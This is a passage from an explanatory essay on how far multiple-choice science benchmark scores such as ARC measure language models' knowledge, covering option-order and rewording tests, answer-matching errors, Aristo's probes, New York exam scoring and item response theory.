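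Ratings work less well if they are coarse. More than 90% of Llama's ratings were multiples of 10, so two options often tied for first place. On 15% of the questions, whether Llama was right depended on how the software broke the tie. This happened on only 3% of the questions for Claude, which gave finer ratings.

The two experiments used different models, which may explain part of the disagreement. But both hid the other options, and doing so lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score by only 2 points. This suggests that much of Llama 3.1 70B's 29-point drop came from using the probability of the text to judge whether an option was right.

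### Moving the options and reading the answer

All-options scoring has its own weakness, because the model's choice can depend on the order of the options. Hanna and Feng rotated the options so that each appeared once in every position. GPT-4.1 mini failed to choose the same option every time on 6% of the Challenge questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 8%, Qwen 2.5 7B on 14% and Llama 3.1 8B on 30%.

A model that changes its answer to a question when the order changes must be wrong in at least one order. The share of questions that Llama answered correctly in every order is therefore at most 70%, compared with its score of 77.2% in the original order. For GPT-4.1 mini, the share is at most 94%, compared with a score of 95.8%. Some answers may have changed for reasons other than order, because commercial services can return different answers to identical requests.

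Llama's accuracy depended only slightly on which position held the right answer, so its instability did not come mainly from a fixed preference for A or D. Its answer probably changed on questions where it was close to guessing. Averaging over many questions hides this instability, so a benchmark score can be fairly stable even if many individual answers are not. When Hanna and Feng took the most common answer across all orders of the options, Llama's score rose to 80.6%, and to 88.4% if it also reasoned before each answer.

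#### When the software misreads the answer

Evaluation software can pick out the wrong option from a model's written answer. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, warns about programs that take the first capital letter as the choice. If a model writes "Answer: C", such a program records A.

Hanna and Feng measured how much a model's score can depend on the method used to match its replies to the answer options. In one experiment, the models saw the options and replied in words. Qwen scored 89.3% when a language model did the matching and 78.8% when a program compared the text. The program could not match 137 of Qwen's 1,172 replies to any option, and each of those counted as wrong. Qwen scored 89.3% on the replies the program could match, so the ten-point difference came from the program and not from Qwen's knowledge of science.

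The text-matching program did far worse when the models replied without seeing the options, because their replies were then less likely to resemble the wording of any option. GPT-4.1 mini scored 53.4% when this program matched its replies to the options and 94.6% when a language model did. Someone who saw only the first figure might conclude that the model knew little more than half of the science.

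A score below chance can be a sign of such a problem. In *Correct but Unselectable*, Ma, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which a small model writes several candidate answers and a selector picks one. It scored 5.6% on the graduate-level questions of GPQA Diamond, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Some candidates were unfinished or lacked the required letter. Completing and reformatting them raised the score to 19.2% with the same selector. That is still below chance, so the score remained a poor measure of what the model knew.

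### Aristo's five probes

None of these experiments changes what a question means. Clark and colleagues also wrote or borrowed questions that tested particular skills of language and reasoning. They gave five sets of these questions, called probes, to Aristo without training it on them:

| Skill | Example | Aristo's score | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Which of four people is not tall? | 94% | 25% |
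| Conjunction | Which of four people is big and blue? | 80% to 98% | 25% |
| Polarity | Which activity will harm global stability, and which will help it? | 67.1% | 25% |
| Factuality | If someone regretted that a thing happened, did it happen? | 66.5% | about 33% |
| Counting | How many objects is Daniel holding? | 6% | 25% |

The negation and conjunction probes gave Aristo short descriptions in place of the sentences it normally retrieved. In one, Alan, Bob and Charlie are tall and David is short, and Aristo had to choose the person who is not tall. In the conjunction probe, it scored 98% when the question named two properties, 95% with three, 94% with four and 80% with five. It scored 75% when one of the five properties was negated.

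Systems may have earned some of these scores with simpler methods. David is the only person described as short, so a system could choose him as the exception without understanding "not". In a conjunction question, the right person is the one whose description shares the most words with the question. Matching words this way also works on the published example with five properties and a negation. It asks who is old, red, light, big and not short, but all four people are tall, so "not short" excludes nobody.

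Each item in the Polarity test is a pair of questions with the same two options, and changing one word reverses the answer. In one pair, the options are decreasing water pollution and increasing population growth. The expected answer is population growth when the question asks about a negative effect on global stability, and less pollution when it asks about a positive one. Aristo had to get both questions right to score a point, so guessing would earn 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%. A system that looked only at the options would give the same answer both times and score zero. Aristo scored 67.1%, so it often responded correctly to the changed word. Some of its failures may have come from not knowing the relevant facts rather than from missing the change.

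Clark and colleagues found the same behaviour on a question about how a city can encourage people to save energy. The options were lower parking fees, cheaper gasoline, and cheaper bus and subway fares, and Aristo correctly chose the cheaper fares. When the researchers changed the options to more expensive gasoline and more expensive fares, it correctly chose more expensive gasoline. A program that only associated public transport with saving energy would have chosen the fares both times and got the second version wrong.

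#### Why counting fell below chance

In the counting probe, Aristo read a few sentences such as "Daniel picked up the football" and "Daniel dropped the football" and chose how many objects Daniel was holding, from zero to three. It scored 6%, while random guessing would have scored 25%.

Aristo often chose "three", which was very rarely correct in this dataset. The questions were so similar that a slight preference for that option was enough to decide many of them. A system that always picks the same option scores the percentage of questions for which that option is correct. If "three" had been correct 40% of the time, Aristo could have scored around 40% without being any better at counting.

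Counting was also the skill Aristo's training had covered least. Clark and colleagues noted that Aristo could do all these tasks almost perfectly if they trained it on them. The low scores therefore show which skills it had not picked up from science exams and general reading tests but could still learn. The team concluded from the other four probes that "some form of reasoning" was taking place, though not as systematically as in a person. The polarity results support this conclusion better than the higher scores on negation and conjunction do.

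### Rewording questions for newer models

Most recent experiments of this kind keep the answer the same and change only the wording. If a model has memorised a question or depends on a familiar phrase in it, rewording it should lower the model's score.

Navarro Carranza tried this with 300 Easy and 299 Challenge questions from ARC's dev sets. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each answered the original questions and then versions that the other had rewritten. The options stayed the same:

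| Model answering | Questions | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Easy | 90% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Challenge | 89% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | Easy | 84% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | Challenge | 75% | 69% |

The scores fell by 6 to 10 points, which Navarro Carranza takes as a sign that the models may rely partly on memorised questions or superficial patterns. But some of the rewritten questions had gained or lost information. The automatic checks tested whether the new text was long enough and different from the original, but not whether it meant the same thing. On 300 questions, a 6-point fall is 18 questions, so a fairly small number of bad rewrites could account for most of it.

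Better rewrites seem to do less damage. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, had GPT-4o reword questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including ARC. They also made word-level changes such as adding typing errors and extra spaces, deleting small words, and splitting or merging words. In a check of all their types of changes, 99.8% of the sampled questions kept all the crucial information. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the losses were:

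| Model | Reworded by GPT-4o | Word-level changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 points | 6.5 points |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.7 points | 9.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.9 points | 7.5 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.6 points | 8.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 points | 9.4 points |

Each figure is the loss from the most harmful change of its type, so a typical change would lower scores by less. Even the most harmful rewording lowered the scores of the two 8-billion-parameter models by less than one point, although these models are only slightly larger than Navarro Carranza's. The quality of the rewriting may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may also have made some questions easier by putting them into plainer, more standard English.

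GPT-5 is an exception. It lost more from rewording than any other model in the table, but the researchers had set it to reason as little as possible, and it might have done better with more reasoning. The figures are averages over six benchmarks, most of them not about school science, so they don't show how much rewording would affect GPT-5's or Claude's ARC scores.

Lower scores on questions with typing errors are weak evidence of memorisation, because a model can also lose points by misreading a misspelled word. Memorisation would be a better explanation if clear rewording lowered scores as much as the errors did, but for most of these models it lowered them far less.

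Another way to change a question is to add irrelevant information. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a red herring, a misleading detail that didn't affect the answer, to problems from a graduate economics exam. Accuracy fell by about 12 points, whether or not a model reasoned by default. The models still wrote complete explanations that agreed with their wrong answers, and if anything they rated the altered problems as easier. School science questions are much simpler, so the loss on ARC could well be smaller. But exam writers seldom include details meant only to distract, so a high exam score is little evidence that a model can ignore them.

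### Where the results agree and conflict

In these experiments on ARC, the better models changed fewer answers when the options were reordered. Reordering changed 30% of the answers of a model that scored 77%, but only 6% of the answers of one that scored 96%. Hiding the question lowered even a strong model's score by about 40 points. A score near 95% therefore cannot come mainly from the layout of the test or from clues in the options.

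The experiments support different interpretations of what happens when a model sees all the options together. Borchmann argues that this removes an unfair obstacle, since students see them together too. The choices-only tests suggest that it also gives the model extra information, because the options reveal something about the question and about each other. Both can be true, and a single score can't separate the two effects. In Hanna and Feng's test, GPT-4.1 mini rated the options one at a time, so it could not compare them, yet it lost only 2 points. Strong models can apparently use the relationships between the options when the question is missing, but hardly need them when they can see it.

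Newer models score higher than Aristo did when given only the answer choices. This could mean that they take more shortcuts, but greater knowledge of science should also raise the score, even for a model that makes full use of the question when it has one. Such knowledge helps a model guess what the options are about and rule out false statements among them.

Rewording tests and the polarity probe can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. A program that read only the options would give the same answer however the question was reworded, so it would look perfectly robust, but it would score zero on polarity pairs. A small loss from rewording is therefore reassuring only if the model also changes its answer when the meaning changes. Aristo often did so in 2019, on questions with two options. Reversing the meaning of ARC questions in the same way would be a stricter test of current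 models than rewording the questions again.

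## Comparing AI scores with students' scores

Aristo scored 91.6% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in New York's grade 8 science exam. In 2019, Clark and colleagues compared this result with the state's standards for students, which count a final score of 65 as "Meeting the Standards" and 85 or more as "Meeting the Standards with Distinction". They wrote that if these standards applied equally to the questions Aristo answered, it had earned the distinction on that part of the exam. They called the comparison "somewhat loose" and added that science as a whole requires much more.

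### How New York calculated the final score

Students could earn up to 85 points on the written test and 50 on the practical part. Teachers used a chart to convert the two totals into a final score between 0 and 100, so the final score was not simply the percentage of correct answers. Clark and colleagues gave the weights of exam and laboratory work as roughly 60:40, close to the ratio of the available points (63:37).

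But the practical part had much less influence on the final score than that. In the June 2019 chart from the New York State Education Department's *New York State Grade 8 Intermediate-Level Science Test* (2019), a student with full marks on the written test and none on the practical part gets 85, while a student with the reverse gets 15. This matches the department's original plan for the exam, in which the practical part counted for 15%.

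The written score that a student needed depended on the practical score:

| Practical points (out of 50) | Written points needed for 65 | Written points needed for 85 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 (53%) | 68 (80%) |
| 25 | 51 (60%) | 74 (87%) |
| 0 | 62 (73%) | 85 (100%) |

Aristo could not have attempted the practical part. In it, students sort plastic creatures with an identification key, examine a specimen under a microscope, roll a golf ball down a ramp, and measure blocks of wood to predict how they will behave in water. Without any practical points, Aristo would have needed a perfect score on the written test to earn the distinction.

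If the exam had the same mix of questions as in 2023, Aristo's accuracy on the 22 questions it could handle would have earned about 20 points. The chart converts that to a final score of 25, in the lowest of the state's four levels. Even with all 45 multiple-choice questions right, Aristo would have scored only 50. But it would not have received a valid score, because the manual in the New York State Education Department's *New York State Grade 8 Intermediate-Level Science Test* (2022) requires students to answer at least one question on each part.

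These calculations count every question Aristo skipped as wrong. Clark and colleagues instead assumed that a mark of 85 was as hard to reach on the diagram-free multiple-choice questions alone as on the whole exam. Testing that assumption properly would require students' scores on those questions.

Results from a high-school biology exam give a rough idea of how students' scores differ between multiple-choice and written questions. The New York State Education Department's *New York State Regents Examination in Living Environment* (2020) lists the share of students who answered each question correctly in June 2019. The average was 68% for the 52 multiple-choice questions and 59% for the 33 written ones. Guessing could explain the whole difference, since correcting for guessing among four options lowers the 68% to 58%.

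If the same is true at grade 8, a student who barely earned the distinction, with between half and full marks on the practical part, would have scored about 83% to 89% on the multiple-choice questions. Aristo's 91.6% is above that range, though the margin is small for a test of 119 questions. The comparison may therefore be about right for this one type of question.

The AI score can't be compared with the distinction itself, because New York awards the distinction for "superior understanding" of the science and superior skills, and judges these from the whole exam, including written answers, diagrams and practical work.

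### The evidence behind a student's score

Even for a student, it takes evidence to get from a number of correct answers to a claim about understanding. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its makers say it measures. The technical report on the Living Environment exam, which the testing company Pearson prepared, sets out New York's evidence. It uses the answers of all 229,272 students who took the exam in June 2019:

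| Kind of evidence | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Content coverage | Whether the questions follow a plan that sets the weight of each topic | For example, 10–20% on scientific inquiry |
| Difficulty | Share of students who answer a question correctly | 30% to 92%, average 65% |
| Discrimination | Correlation between the score on one question and the total score | 0.23 to 0.62, average 0.46 |
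| Reliability | Consistency of scores across questions, from 0 to 1 | 0.96 |
| Dimensionality | Share of the variation in answers that one common factor explains | 22.36% |

New York teachers write and review the questions, and students try them out before they appear on an exam. This ties the exam closely to what schools teach.

Discrimination helps to identify bad questions. Students with high total scores should be more likely than other students to choose the right option and less likely to choose each wrong one. The technical report states that every wrong option fit this pattern, but its table shows two exceptions. On question 23, which only 34% of students got right, choosing one of the wrong options had a correlation of +0.10 with the total score. This can mean that the option misleads strong students or that the answer key needs checking.

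The measure of reliability is called coefficient alpha:

α = N/(N − 1) × (1 − S/V)

N is the number of questions, V is the variance of the students' total scores, and S is the sum of the variances of their scores on the separate questions. When students who do well on some questions also do well on others, V is much larger than S, and alpha is close to 1.

The dimensionality result also suggests that the questions measure something in common. A widely used rule of thumb is that one factor should explain at least 20% of the variation. The next factor explained only about 2%. This analysis cannot identify the main factor. The technical report says it is reasonable to assume that it is the knowledge the exam is meant to test, but reading ability may contribute too. Students still learning English had an average final score of 56, compared with 77 for the others.

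Comparing the results with other tests of the same knowledge would help settle this. The technical report describes collecting such data as complex and costly, and relies partly on the fact that teachers who know the curriculum write the questions.

### Why this evidence does not carry over to machines

Content coverage is the only one of the five kinds of evidence in the table that depends on the questions alone. The other four describe how a particular group of students answered them. New York uses estimates of difficulty to keep its exams comparable from year to year, but even these should hold only for random samples from "the same examinee population", which does not include language models.

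Suppose 20 language models with equal ability take the exam and make unrelated errors. The variance of their total scores will be about the same as the sum of the variances for the separate questions, so alpha, the measure of reliability, will be close to zero. The same questions gave an alpha of 0.96 for students, but they can't reliably rank these models.

The common factor matters even more for interpreting a score. An exam can cover only a small part of a subject, so teachers assume that a student who answers 85 questions well could answer many others. This is reasonable because students who do well in one area tend to do well in others, and they have taken similar courses and share much everyday knowledge. Aristo scored above 90% on science questions but 6% on counting a few objects, which would be very surprising in a student.

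In *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, a chapter for the OECD written when GPT-3 was a leading language model, Davis makes this argument about human tests in general. Test designers assume that everyone taking the test has the basic features of human intelligence. When people do well, we can conclude with some confidence that they know the material, but Davis considers the same conclusion "altogether unreliable" for an AI system. Tests also leave out abilities that matter in practice. For example, they don't reward answering "I don't know", although a system that people rely on needs to recognise when it doesn't know.

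Many of the chapter's examples of AI failures are out of date, but its main point, about what a test score can establish, also applies to better models. Researchers would still have to show that models that do well on the exam also do well on other tasks requiring the same science, as they would for students. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, makes a similar point in the 2024 essay *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*. A model that beats people on a benchmark called "reading comprehension" isn't necessarily better than they are at reading comprehension, partly because a test score may predict real-world performance less well for a machine than for a person.

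Exam boards check whether a question is unfair to one group by comparing students from two groups who have the same total score. If one group does much worse on the question, it may depend on something other than the subject. New York's analysts compared groups by gender, ethnicity and whether students were still learning English. Researchers could compare students with language models in the same way, though they would need models with scores similar to the students'.

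Validity also depends on how people use the scores. The grade 8 exam exists mainly to identify students who need extra help, and schools must provide it to those who score below 65. Evidence that the exam identifies these students well would not show that it is a good measure of progress in AI.

### Does an AI program have a mental age?

When a program takes a children's test, people may use its score to give it an age. A 2013 paper about ConceptNet, an AI system that used a collection of everyday facts, was titled "Verbal IQ of a Four-Year Old Achieved by an AI System". Several technology websites repeated the claim, and one headline called the system "as smart as a 4-year-old".

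Davis objected in 2014 that a four-year-old can make up stories, chat, invent words and occasionally follow directions, and that ConceptNet could do none of these. We can roughly infer what else a child can do from the child's age, because most children develop these abilities at similar ages. But a program can be far better than any person at one task and worse than a small child at another. Davis concluded that "there is no such thing as the mental age of an AI program", and that it hardly mattered to AI research which questions a 12-year-old could answer.

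Current models can write stories and hold conversations, so they would pass several of the tests that ConceptNet failed. But they don't have a mental age either, because their abilities don't develop in the order a child's do.

Clark and colleagues had a different reason for using school exams. Many of the successes of language technology were on tests that AI researchers had made themselves, such as SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, whereas the Regents exams were written by people with no stake in whether Aristo did well. Davis had accepted that researchers who write their own tests may choose problems that suit their methods, but he expected this to distort the results less than using tests designed for people.

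An independent test is useful for measuring a program's progress even if the program has no mental age. Aristo's rise from 63% to 91.6% on grade 8 questions is good evidence of progress, and would be just as good if we didn't know the questions' grade level. However, the test was only partly independent, because New York's examiners wrote the questions but AI researchers decided which types to include.

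Davis thought the only serious advantage of school exams was that the public readily accepts success on them. He also saw a danger in this, because readers may assume that a program that passes a high-school physics exam understands physics as well as a high-school senior.

### Are the same questions hard for students and machines?

An age or grade would still be a useful description if the questions that are harder for students were also harder for machines. Aristo's early results suggest that they might be. Clark and Etzioni reported in 2016 that its scores fell from 75% at grade 4 to 41% at grade 12.

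ARC shows a much weaker pattern. The grade-by-grade counts that Clark and colleagues published in 2018 give the share of questions that both of their simple programs got wrong:

| Grade | Questions in ARC | Share in the Challenge Set |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 270 | 35% |
| 4 | 824 | 28% |
| 5 | 1,607 | 31% |
| 6 | 263 | 32% |
| 7 | 929 | 40% |
| 8 | 3,211 | 33% |
| 9 | 683 | 34% |

The share of questions in the Challenge Set is about the same at grade 3 as at grade 9. The low share at grade 4 may be due to New York's Regents exams, which supply 256 of the 824 questions for that grade. Only about 20% of all Regents questions in ARC are in the Challenge Set. If that is also true of the grade 4 Regents questions, the share for the remaining grade 4 questions is 32%, close to the average for the whole collection.

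These results don't necessarily contradict Aristo's. ARC stops at grade 9, and Aristo's scores dropped most between grades 8 and 12. Grade 12 questions use more specialised terms, and their answers are probably stated plainly in ordinary text less often. Grade is also a poor measure of difficulty, even for students, because each exam includes both easy and hard questions. A hard grade 3 question may be harder than an easy grade 8 one.

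#### Measuring difficulty from the answers

Item response theory avoids this problem by estimating the difficulty of each question and the ability of each examinee together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))),

where θ is the examinee's ability and β is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the examinee has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. This is a simpler version of the curve that Land and Bikel used to look for wrong answer keys.

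New York uses the Rasch model for its exams. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models. They collected 5,611 models' answers to 1,170 ARC test questions from a public leaderboard and used them to estimate how difficult each question was for the models. To check the estimates, they tested newer models whose answers had not been used, and these also scored lower on the questions estimated to be harder.

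Kordi and colleagues then compared the estimates with each question's school grade, experts' ratings of it as easy, medium or hard, and two scales for the kind of thinking it requires. These human judgments were all only weakly related to how hard the questions were for language models. The researchers concluded that different things are hard for models and for people.

The study doesn't fully establish this, because it compared the models' results with labels rather than students' results. Experts can misjudge what students find difficult, and a question's grade level is a poor guide to how many students in that grade will get it right. The study also used almost exactly as many ARC questions as there are in the Challenge Set's test portion. If these questions came from there, they excluded those that simple programs could answer, which could have weakened the correlations.

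Kordi and colleagues also sorted the questions in each of six datasets into ten groups by difficulty, then trained models on one group at a time. The training helped most on groups of similar difficulty and less as the difference in difficulty grew. Sometimes it lowered a model's score on a group of very different difficulty. A teacher may expect a student who has mastered hard problems to manage easy ones, but that expectation is less safe for a model trained this way.

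Human difficulty ratings predict models' accuracy somewhat better in competition mathematics. *RIDE* (2025) compared problems' ratings on a scale made for people with language models' average accuracy and found a rank correlation of −0.52, where −1 would mean that accuracy always fell as ratings rose. Models therefore tended to do worse on problems rated harder, but with many exceptions.

#### Comparing models with people's actual answers

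A stronger test compares models with people on the same questions. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) did this for several sets of exam questions, including some from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test of American students. The study compared the probability each model assigned to the correct option with how often people chose it.

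If models and people found the same questions hard, the two figures would rise and fall together. The correlations were highest on a set of intermediate-level reading questions, ranging from 0.32 to 0.56 across models. For NAEP, most of the significant correlations were in reading and grade 8 history. In some cases, the models gave the correct option more probability on questions that people found harder. Neither model size nor model family had a clear effect.

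Even a correlation of 0.56 explains only about 31% of the variation. Reading and history questions may also differ from science questions. In a reading test, the passage contains most of the information needed, while the difficulty of a science question often depends on whether the test-taker has learned a particular fact.

New York's data would allow a direct comparison in science. The state publishes its old biology exams, and the technical report gives students' success rate on every question. Researchers could give the June 2019 exam to many models and compare their results with the students' on each question. They would need to include some weaker models, because the strongest would probably make too few errors to compare.

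#### Difficulty in different languages

If a question measures scientific knowledge, translating it should not greatly change its difficulty for a model that performs well in both languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tested this by comparing models' answers to the same questions in several languages. On MMLU, a benchmark covering many academic subjects, the questions' order of difficulty was moderately similar across languages, and more similar for science than for other subjects. This suggests that the difficulty of the science questions comes more from their content than from their wording.

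Discrimination, by contrast, hardly carried over between languages on MGSM, a set of mathematics problems. The average rank correlation was 0.10, and between English and Japanese it was slightly negative. A question that separates models well in one language may therefore do so poorly in another, even though the mathematics is the same. We can infer even less about models from New York's discrimination figures, because they come from students.

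### What a saturated test can still tell

A test is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. ARC is saturated, since even small models now score about 95% on its Challenge Set. Exam boards try to prevent this with students. According to the technical report, questions that nearly everyone gets right add very little information, and New York may remove them before they reach an exam.

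In the Rasch model, the information that a question provides about an examinee's ability is P(1 − P), where P is the examinee's chance of answering it correctly. This is 0.25 when P is 50%, 0.0475 when P is 95%, and about 0.01 when P is 99%. It therefore takes about five questions at 95%, or about 25 at 99%, to provide as much information as one question at 50%, and wrong answer keys reduce the information further.

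A saturated test can still distinguish between weaker models, such as small ones designed to run on a phone or models early in training. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 77% on the Challenge Set when it saw all the answer options, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

Developers often change a finished model, for example by compressing it to make it cheaper to run, and the test can also show whether the change made the model worse. If the model's score on the 1,172 test questions fell from 95% to 92%, the drop would be about three times the standard error of the difference, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers can use the same questions to see whether a model does worse in another language or without answer options.

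A low score is still informative for another reason. If a new model gets only 60% under conditions where similar models get 95%, and the software has read its answers correctly, the model is weak in school science or in understanding the questions. A score of 95% is much less informative because so many different models now reach it.
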